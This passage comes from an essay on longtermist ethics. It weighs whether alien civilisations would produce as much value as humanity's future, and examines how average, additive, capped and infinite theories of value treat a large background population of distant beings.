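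To show that effective action doesn't require experience, he imagines a time machine that performs random actions and then resets the universe unless it ends up full of paperclips. The only history that survives is one in which factories appear, defend themselves and spread through space. The machine never plans or feels anything, though an observer would think a cunning mind was behind it.

The time machine succeeds because it can retry without limit. Each member of an evolved species has only one brain and one attempt, and consciousness might help it succeed. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, suggests that consciousness is useful for planning and for modelling oneself. He thinks it moderately likely that most intelligent civilisations have consciousness, though he admits he may be unable to imagine intelligence without it.

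At Tremlett's symposium, Moorhouse used octopuses to argue that consciousness may arise easily. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates was a worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If octopuses are conscious, either consciousness evolved more than once or that worm, with perhaps a thousand nerve cells, already had it.

Soares would question whether clever behaviour shows that octopuses are conscious. Suppose what matters morally is a person's silent thought "I sneezed" after sneezing. A dog's sneeze would not show that it had this thought, because dogs sneeze for their own reasons and the thought is a separate process. Similarly, an octopus might solve puzzles and avoid injury without whatever further process makes humans conscious. This is a fair warning about inferring experience from behaviour, but it gives no reason to think the further process is rare.

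Human ancestry doesn't guarantee a conscious future either, because machines without feelings could replace humans. Soares also leaves open whether a civilisation has to be conscious to be worth having. He finds it plausible that people would, on reflection, strongly prefer a universe of unfeeling aliens with a strange culture and history to an empty one.

### Compassion and cruelty

Conscious aliens could still be much crueller than we are, or much kinder. Tomasik, whose main concern is suffering, thinks humans are probably more empathetic than the average civilisation. We seem more empathetic than most animals on Earth, perhaps because of parental care and trade, though he notes that any technological species might need some of the same traits. He also points out that people tend to agree with the morals they grew up with. That explains why we would prefer a human future, but that preference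 isn't independent evidence that humans are kinder.

Human settlement could nevertheless cause more suffering than alien settlement. Our descendants might simulate minds like their own, for science or entertainment, and those minds would be more likely to suffer in ways we recognise than the minds a random alien species would simulate.

Tomasik shows that much also depends on who ends up controlling our expansion. Suppose compassionate humans would cause half a unit of suffering by settling our region, and aliens would cause a whole unit. If there is an even chance that a rogue AI or ruthless competition takes over our expansion and also causes a whole unit, settlement from Earth causes 0.75 units on average. Settling the region is then less bad than leaving it alone only if aliens are more than 75% likely to settle it otherwise.

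He thought a probability that high was hard to defend. But if we replace his probability with the share of our resources that aliens would use, the threshold is between Finnveden's estimate of 64% and Riché's of 84%. If rogue AIs caused no suffering, and aliens lost control to them as often as we did, the threshold would be 50%, which both estimates exceed.

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a 2021 passage by Anthony DiGiovanni, who is less willing to call humans unusually kind. He credits people with extending moral concern from their own tribes to other humans and partly to animals, but he also points to factory farming, the genocides of the 19th and 20th centuries, and a degree of planned aggression that is unique among primates. He concludes that we should concentrate on making future lives better, whoever lives them, rather than on raising or lowering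 the probability of extinction.

Tomasik suggests in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* that a civilisation descended from bonobos might be more compassionate than ours, and one descended from chimpanzees much less so, though both species are our close relatives. Simon Knutsson had pointed out to him that any species capable of settling space would need to cooperate, which might make it more peaceful. Tomasik replied that a species could also keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through fierce loyalty to its own group and no concern for outsiders.

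### What we can expect and what we can change

At Tremlett's symposium, John objected that we can steer our own future but not an alien one. Riché replied that his hypothesis was about expected value. John said he had not misunderstood, and that he thought the future could go in many directions of very different value.

Riché and John could both be right, because they were partly talking about different quantities. Suppose a civilisation from Earth and an average alien one would each produce 1 unit of value from the same resources, and that aliens would use 84% of our resources if we died out. Our survival then adds 1 − 0.84 = 0.16, while improving our own future from 1 to 1.2 would add 0.2. Riché hypothesises that both civilisations start at 1, and John argues that we can raise only ours.

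The two quantities affect each other. If we are going to make the improvement, our survival adds 1.2 − 0.84 = 0.36, more than twice as much as before. John can therefore object to treating us as replaceable if he expects people to steer our future well.

However, he told the symposium that if our civilisation spreads through space, it will probably achieve only about 0.0001% of all possible value. On that estimate, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of using 1% of the universe ideally would be worth a hundred times as much as preventing extinction. Someone who expects so little from humanity by default has no obvious reason to think that the average alien civilisation would do worse.

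MacAskill objected that it is arbitrary to compare aliens with our future as it stands rather than with our future after we have worked to improve it. We can avoid this by treating both sides alike and averaging over the efforts each is likely to make. If half of all civilisations raise their value from 1 to 1.2, the average alien civilisation is worth 1.1. If we are as likely as they are to make the effort, we are also worth 1.1. If we are certain to make it, we are worth 1.2, and the average alien civilisation produces about 92% as much value as we do.

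An evidential reasoner should expect a smaller gap, because our decision to make the effort is some evidence that civilisations like ours do the same. But aliens who work to improve their future do so by their own standards, which may not be ours.

### If there are moral truths

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, aliens may be as able to discover those truths as they are to discover mathematics. This idea also supports Bostrom's case for deferring to a cosmic host. But Tomasik, who doubts that moral truths exist, points out that a civilisation would still have to act on any it discovered.

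At Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill doubted that everyone would come to hold the correct moral views and act on them, even with help from advanced AI. Riché's hypothesis could still hold, because similarity requires only that aliens are as likely to succeed as we are. If both fail equally often, they are still equally valuable on average.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this kind. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes Finnveden, who says this gives them a reason to expect less from aliens, since another human is more likely to share your values than an alien is. He doesn't know how strong this reason is, because goals might converge to some extent.

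How much anti-realism favours humans depends on which values you hold. St Jules, an anti-realist, told the symposium that he expects people to come to agree that unnecessary suffering is worth preventing when doing so takes little sacrifice. He expects lasting disagreement about population ethics, what counts as conscious, and whether nature matters for its own sake. If you care about something any social species would come to want, aliens will do about as well as humans. If almost nobody shares your values, humans and aliens will both do badly. John is close to this position, since he thinks at most a handful of people share his exact values and puts the chance that humanity will converge on them at around two in a million. Human ancestry makes a large difference only for values that are common among humans and rare elsewhere, which might include humour or romantic love.

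Those values would also have to last. One commenter argued that if values are arbitrary, even purely human descendants would be very unlikely to keep anything like ours for billions of years. The advantage of being human would then be temporary, unless an early generation locked in its values.

Riché thinks an impartial anti-realist should treat humans and aliens alike. In a comment on the post that gives the 95% to 99% guess, he says that if you value something only because humans value it, to be impartial you should also value things only because aliens value them. Soares, who also thinks our values come from us and not from the universe, disagrees. He wants humans to care about aliens' welfare even if the aliens would happily kill us, but he sees no reason to be indifferent between their goals and ours. If one alien species were about to wipe out a weaker one, he would want us to protect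 the victims rather than seek a compromise between the two species.

Soares's position seems better. Being impartial about whose welfare counts doesn't require being impartial about every goal, since some goals involve harming others.

Someone who is unsure about moral realism will find it hard to reach Riché's figures. Suppose you think aliens would produce as much value as we would if there are moral truths, and a fifth as much if there aren't. If a good human future is worth the same either way, you would have to be about 94% confident in realism to expect aliens to produce 95% as much value as us.

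### Evidence from a sample of one

We have observed only one civilisation. That may be enough for a reasonable guess about how much good the average civilisation does, but it can't show how much civilisations vary or how many turn out badly. We are also judging our civilisation by standards we learned from it.

Learning more about humanity's future would be of limited help in comparing us with other civilisations, because what we learned could apply to them too. If people abandoned factory farming once good substitutes became cheap, we would have reason to expect more good from humanity, but also from other civilisations, which might improve in the same way as they grew richer. To show that humans are unusual, we would need evidence that distinguishes what is peculiar to us from what any technological species would be like.

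DiGiovanni cites work by Joseph Henrich suggesting that impartial values depend heavily on culture, which would make them less likely among aliens. He adds that the cultures that produced these values may result from economic forces that would also operate elsewhere. Historians could test the economic explanation by looking for similar values in societies that became rich with little contact with each other. Because all humans have similar brains, finding such values would be only modest evidence that aliens would share them, while not finding them would be stronger evidence that aliens wouldn't.

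Animals whose intelligence evolved separately from ours can also provide evidence. If biologists worked out which processes make humans conscious and found the same ones in octopuses, Soares's odds would look too low. If octopuses solved similar problems without those processes, his doubts would be more convincing.

An expanding civilisation elsewhere would provide a second example. If astronomers found that it had taken over every star it reached, including those with living planets, that would be evidence that it lacked concern for others. If it had avoided the living planets, that would suggest restraint, though astronomers couldn't tell from starlight whether anyone there was happy.

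## Whether adding good lives matters less when many exist already

On some theories of value but not others, the happiness of a distant civilisation would matter to our plans even if it never came near us. Suppose nobody else will ever use the galaxies we could reach, so competition and replacement are not concerns. Other civilisations are then a background population, beings whose existence and welfare our choices can't affect.

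### Sums and averages

On the additive view, a world's value is the sum of the values of the lives in it. The simplest version, total utilitarianism, adds up everyone's welfare. On the average view, a world's value depends only on the average welfare of everyone who ever lives.

Suppose 1,000 beings live elsewhere, each with a welfare of 100, and we could add 100 lives at 50, which are well worth living. Total welfare would rise by 5,000, from 100,000 to 105,000. If the others were only at 20, it would still rise by 5,000, from 20,000 to 25,000. So on the additive view, minds we never meet can't change the value of what we add. But average welfare would fall from 100 to about 95.5 in the first case and rise from 20 to about 22.7 in the second. If the average is what matters, the same 100 lives make the world worse in one case and better in the other, even though the two populations never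 learn of each other.

If superior intelligences are common and much happier than we are, the average view therefore counts against filling our galaxies with lives like ours, but it need not favour leaving them empty. Suppose the same resources could support either the hundred lives at 50 or ten lives at 150. An additive view based on total welfare favours the hundred, whose total is 5,000 rather than 1,500. The average view also favours the hundred if the other intelligences are at 20. If the others are at 100, it favours the ten, who raise the average to about 100.5. The existence of much happier intelligences elsewhere would therefore give someone who holds the average view a reason to want a few extremely happy descendants rather than many fairly happy ones.

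Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026) points out that economists nearly always use averages to compare populations, and that few people would say a country is doing better than its neighbour just because more people live there. Adding up welfare also leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If a wonderful life is worth 100 and a life barely worth living is worth 1, then a little over a trillion lives barely worth living count as better than ten billion wonderful ones.

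Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) argues for judging outcomes by average wellbeing, using the example of a family deciding whether to have another child. It holds that a child who is never born should be given no weight, so the family should not have the child if everyone else would be better off without the birth. This is persuasive for a family that has to share its resources, but it gives no reason to include people on an unreachable planet in the average, since they lose nothing when a child is born here.

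### Ancient Egyptians and distant aliens

The best-known objection to the average view concerns the dead rather than aliens. In *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), Jeff McMahan objected that on this view, whether to have a child depends partly on how numerous and well off people were in the Stone Age. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gave the example of the ancient Egyptians. If they were very happy, a child born today is more likely to lower the average, yet he argued that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

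Parfit also imagined a hell in which nearly everyone's life is much worse than nothing, and the tyrants in charge promise to torment any new children slightly less. On the average view, people there should have children, because adding lives at −90 raises an average of −100. The average view also implies that if the universe were full of suffering aliens, it would be good to create miserable people on Earth, as long as they were less miserable than the average.

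Defenders of the average view reply that every theory of population ethics seems to have unpalatable implications, as Pressman's *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015) observes. Grill's *The Sum of Averages* (2023) answers the charge that the view favours the early death of anyone less happy than average by noting that the dead still count, and that dying early usually lowers a person's lifetime welfare and so the average too. Grill likes averages because a high average shows that a population is flourishing, whereas a huge total might only mean that a great many people have lives barely worth living. The number of future people doesn't seem important to him as long as humanity continues and there are enough people for rich and varied lives.

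The average could leave out the Egyptians and the aliens if it counted only the people we know about. McMahan considered this version and showed that what we should do then changes with our knowledge. Suppose we know of 10,000 people, all at welfare level 1, and can add either 100,000 people at level 5 or 1,000 people at level 50. The larger group would bring the average to 4.64 and the smaller to 5.45, so on this view we should add the smaller. If we then find records of a million earlier people, also at level 1, the larger group would bring the average to 1.36 and the smaller to 1.05, so we should add the larger. A radio signal from a million aliens at level 1 would have the same effect.

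Grill's own solution is to average the lifetime welfare of people born in the same period, such as a year, and then add up the averages. The welfare of ancient Egyptians then has no effect on the value of adding a person today. But Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that the welfare of any aliens born in the same year would still affect it, and they seem just as irrelevant. Relativity adds a further problem, because observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant births happen in the same year.

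Adding up the average welfare of the people born in each period seems open to a decisive objection, because the sum can rise even when everyone is worse off. Suppose people with welfare 31 and 21 are born in one period and a person with welfare 11 in the next. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the later period, and all three have 1 less welfare, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45.

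A simpler restriction is to count only lives that our choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give an example of how this goes wrong when outcomes are ranked by average welfare. One generation must create either a person at 0, who will die before the next generation decides anything, or a miserable person at −1, who will live alongside whoever is created next. The next generation will create either one person at 6 or three people at 5. If the person at 0 has died, it prefers the one at 6. If the person at −1 is alive, it prefers the three at 5, because the average is then 3.5 rather than 2.5. The earlier generation foresees this and creates the miserable person, because a person at 0 followed by one at 6 would average only 3. Both generations would have preferred a person at 0 followed by three at 5.

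Without a restriction, however, the Egyptians matter very little. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, compared with about 10¹¹ humans ever. If all these animals count equally, then learning that every human in history was 100 points happier than we thought would raise the average by only 0.000015 points, so a couple deciding whether to have a child can ignore how happy the Egyptians were. Aliens are a more serious problem for the average view, because they could outnumber all the animals that ever lived on Earth and so determine the average.

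### What a large background does to the average view

Tarsney and Thomas's main result is that if the background population is large enough, many non-additive views rank our options just as some additive view would. For the average view, this takes only a little algebra. Let N beings with an average welfare of c exist whatever we do, and suppose we add n lives with an average welfare of w. The average becomes (Nc + nw)/(N + n), so it changes by

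n × (w − c) / (N + n).

If N is far larger than any number of lives we could add, the bottom of the fraction is almost exactly N for every option. Dividing every option by the same number doesn't change their order, so we can rank them by n × (w − c), which counts each new life by the amount its welfare exceeds c. Philosophers call this critical-level utilitarianism, an additive view with a threshold that a new life's welfare must exceed to add value. Here the threshold is c, the background average.

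The result matters most for choices between helping people now and creating more people later. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create 10¹⁷ new people at 1.5. If nobody else ever exists, the average view favours raising the ten billion, since no number of people at 1.5 can bring the average up to 2. If there are also 10²⁰ background beings at 0, it favours creating the new people, because that makes the average about 7.5 million times as high as raising the ten billion would, though the average is tiny either way.

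The average view normally gives human survival no special importance, because it ranks futures by people's average welfare and not by how many people there are. Tarsney and Thomas calculated how much a background population changes this. In their example, ten billion people are alive now at welfare level 1, there is an even chance that a catastrophe will prevent 10¹⁷ future lives at level 2, and the background average is 0. The table shows, as derived from their results, the share of its welfare that the present generation should give up to lower the risk by one in a billion.

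| Background population | Worth giving up, on the average view |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000002% |
| 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| 10²⁰ | 2% |

On the corresponding additive view, the figure is 2% whatever the background. The middle row uses a cautious count of past mammals that gives less weight to small-brained, short-lived animals. The bottom row could represent all the vertebrates in Earth's past, or a thousand alien civilisations as large as ours might become.

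So someone who holds the average view could still agree with Bostrom that survival is overwhelmingly important, but only if future people are better off than the background average. If that average were 100 instead of 0, adding 10¹⁷ lives at 2 would be a disaster on the same enormous scale. Tarsney and Thomas think the average is probably close to zero, and perhaps slightly negative, if the background consists mostly of small animals that die young. If it consists mostly of advanced aliens, they say, "all bets are off". Human survival could then be a great good or a great harm on the average view, depending on the happiness of beings we can never observe, which is the Egyptology objection with much more at stake.

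A large background population also removes much of the average view's original appeal. If the background's average welfare is 0, adding a little over a trillion lives at 1 is again better than adding ten billion at 100, which is nearly the Repugnant Conclusion. If the average is high, the results are arguably worse. With 1,000 beings at 100, adding one life of torment at −100 lowers the average to 99.8, while adding ten happy lives at 50 lowers it to 99.5, so on the average view it is better to add the life of torment.

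Other civilisations could exploit this. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way wants to maximise average welfare and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy wants to maximise total welfare. The Andromedans could create a vast number of small creatures with bland lives worth almost nothing and send us proof. The background average would drop to about zero, and we would start maximising total welfare, as the Andromedans want. Similarly, aliens who wanted us to stay at home could create a vast number of blissful creatures. Nobody could manipulate people who hold the additive view in this way.

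Many views that value equality also come to resemble prioritarianism, an additive view on which a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone worse off. One exception is a view that ranks everyone from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. On this view, if enough superior beings have slightly better lives than some excellent life we could add, adding it can do so much harm that no number of even better lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it "seems crazy".

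This assumes that the background population is certain to be large. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be 10¹³ or 10²⁰ lives, with an average welfare of 0 in both cases. Adding 10¹⁷ lives at 2 raises the average to about 2 if the background is small, but only to about 0.002 if it is large. Nearly all of the expected gain comes from the smaller background, where adding ten times as many lives would hardly help. Someone who maximises expected average welfare should therefore act mostly as if the universe is fairly empty. This is why, in Cook's model, people who care about average welfare should plan mainly for the case where we are alone. They can ignore the near-empty case only if they are sure that enough past animals count towards the average.

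### Ceilings on value

Many people think more good lives are better, but only up to a point. In *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse distinguish a ceiling on the value of the whole universe from a ceiling on the value of the difference we make to it.

Take the universe first, and suppose its value is

100 × T / (T + 1,000),

where T is the number of galaxies full of good lives. The value can approach 100 but never reach it. If we are alone, the first thousand galaxies we fill add 50 and the next thousand add only 16.7, so it makes sense to relax once we have a decent number. If others have already filled a million galaxies, our first thousand add 0.0000997 and our next thousand add 0.0000995.

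On this view, adding good lives matters less when many exist already, by a factor of about 500,000. But the second thousand galaxies are now worth almost exactly as much as the first, because a short enough piece of a curve is nearly straight, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect our share of the universe to be a very short piece. The value of everything else we could do with the galaxies shrinks in about the same proportion, so we would have the same priorities as someone with an additive view. The shrinkage could change a decision if we also had other kinds of reasons that stayed as strong as before, such as a promise to people alive now.

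If there is a 1% chance that we are alone and a 99% chance that others have filled a million galaxies, the first possibility contributes about 5,000 times as much as the second to the expected value of our filling a thousand galaxies. We should then plan as if we were alone, in which case the ceiling does give us a reason to stop early.

If the ceiling on value applies to the difference we make, the number of other civilisations doesn't matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to caring about what happens inside our own bubble, however many other bubbles are rising from the ocean floor. If the ceiling is low enough, a happy civilisation around one star might achieve most of what matters. This view would then be one of the better arguments for a modest future.

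But it has an odd consequence. Suppose a coin toss has settled whether distant aliens produce 0 or 10 units of value, and we don't know which. One project would add 5 either way, leaving the universe at 5 or 15. Another would add 15 if the aliens produce 0 and subtract 4 if they produce 10, leaving the universe at 15 or 6. The second project is better for the universe, because both offer an even chance of 15 but its other outcome is 6 rather than 5. Yet if no difference we make can count for more than 5, the first project is worth 5 and the second is worth (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5 on average. We would therefore choose the first project, even though it is worse for the universe, to be more sure of having helped.

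Suffering creates a further problem for both kinds of ceiling. Parfit argued that there can be no limit to how bad it is to add more suffering. If happiness has a ceiling for the whole universe and suffering does not, happy aliens could make our expansion bad, because they would already have brought the universe close to the ceiling. Our happy lives would then add almost no value, while our wretched ones would count in full. Even one wretched life for every ten billion good ones might be too many. Parfit concluded that we should give up the ceiling on happiness.

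A ceiling on the value of the difference we make causes similar trouble even without aliens. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that a utopia around one star gets us at least halfway to the ceiling, and that any amount of suffering is as bad as the same amount of happiness is good. If we settled all 10²² stars in reach and one part in 10²² went badly, that one star's worth of suffering would remove over half the value of the future. Subtracting suffering from happiness before applying the ceiling avoids this. But then adding one pleasant solar system to a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, would make that future mostly great.

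### More of the same or something new

On an additive view, a copy of something good adds as much value as the original. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if value adds up across space, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value for the resources it uses, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. The arrangement might be the size of a planet, or it might be a brief moment of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. Another copy would add just as much value even if aliens had already built a trillion.

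If variety matters, filling the universe with identical blissful lives might lose nearly all of its potential value. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this as one mistake a future society could make, and giving variety too much weight as another. They don't say which is more likely.

Other civilisations could matter most if variety is what has value. Suppose there are 1,000 worthwhile kinds of life and only the number of kinds that exist anywhere has value. If we are alone, a future with ten kinds adds ten. If others have already produced 900 of the 1,000, ten kinds chosen at random add only one on average, and repeating them across a billion galaxies adds nothing more.

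This view would favour keeping whatever is unique to humans. If advanced civilisations tend to converge on the same efficient pleasures, human jokes and love affairs might add more value than another galaxy filled with those pleasures. (Kahane's suggestion that rarity makes us more precious has a similar implication.) The view would also weaken the case for a large future beyond Earth, since Earth alone could hold many cultures, though settlements that lost touch with each other might develop new ones.

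The answer depends on how finely one divides the kinds. If each person's life is its own kind, nearly every new life adds something, and the view is close to an additive one. If all contented social animals belong to one kind, we may have nothing to add. Nobody has a principled way to choose between these divisions. The value people see in variety may also be mostly local. A planet with a thousand cuisines is a better place to live than a planet with one, even if unreachable aliens have already invented all thousand. Local variety gives us a reason to avoid a uniform future whether or not anyone else exists.

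### Infinite worlds

If the universe goes on forever and has civilisations throughout, the background population is infinite. This is a problem even for the additive view, on which distant minds aren't supposed to affect the value of our actions. The good lives then contain infinite value and the bad lives infinite disvalue, and Bostrom points out in *Infinite Ethics* that adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves an infinite quantity unchanged. The LessWrong entry *Infinities in ethics* gives the example that there will be infinitely many whales whether or not you save the whales. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) note in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that theories such as total utilitarianism then seem to imply that none of our options is better than any other.

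The usual response is to change how we compare worlds, and *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* lists four main ways to do this. Suppose every galaxy in an infinite universe contains 1 unit of value, and we can add 5 units to ours.

- Expansionism adds up the value inside a sphere and lets the sphere grow. Once it includes our galaxy, a sphere of n galaxies contains n + 5 if we act and n if we don't, so acting stays ahead by 5 forever.
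- Hyperreal numbers include infinite numbers that do get bigger when you add to them, so the total with our 5 is larger than the total without it.
- A bounded domain counts only a limited region, such as the part of the universe we can affect.
- Limit-discounting gives later value slightly less weight, which can keep an endless future's total finite, and then lets the discount shrink towards zero. Our contribution approaches 5.

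Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that many such repairs let us reason as if only the finite part we can affect existed. The 100 lives at 50 would then add 5,000 again. A reader of *On infinite ethics* objected that the whole subject is confused, because physicists use infinite sets only where they can define them as limits. The objection may be fair against adding infinities directly, but expansionism relies only on finite sums and how they behave as they grow.

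The repairs have drawbacks. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, says we can't accept both that a world is better if every region is better and that it is better if every person is better off. An endless row of planets might have two people on each, all with a wellbeing of 10, so that every planet contains 20. If the same people were spread out, one to a planet, and each raised to 11, everybody would be better off, but every planet would contain only 11. This is possible because neither the people nor the planets run out. A theory that adds up regions, as expansionism does, ranks the crowded planets higher. Most people would probably prefer the world where everybody is better off.

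The problem is worse for the average view, because an infinite population may have no definite average. If infinitely many beings have welfare 100 and infinitely many have welfare 0, counting them alternately gives an average of 50, while counting two at 100 for each one at 0 gives about 67, even though both methods eventually count everyone. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that an infinite background should make the average view agree exactly with its additive counterpart, but they acknowledge that the average is hard to define. Until someone defines it, the view has no threshold above which adding a life counts as an improvement.

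None of the repairs fully deals with actions that might have infinite effects. Bostrom warns of "fanaticism", in which a theory implies that we should sacrifice anything for a tiny chance of an infinitely good outcome. Tarsney and Wilkinson think that our actions would have infinite predictable effects in some improbable but possible physical scenarios, and that these scenarios leave serious problems unsolved. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a civilisation pursuing infinite value would try the most promising methods first, so additional galaxies might be worth less and less to it.

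An evidential reasoner may be unable to avoid something like infinite effects. If the universe contains infinitely many copies of us, our decision is evidence about what infinitely many others will do, so we can no longer treat the part of the universe at stake as finite. Expansionism can still rank many of these choices, because a growing sphere includes more copies as it expands, and the better policy's lead keeps increasing.
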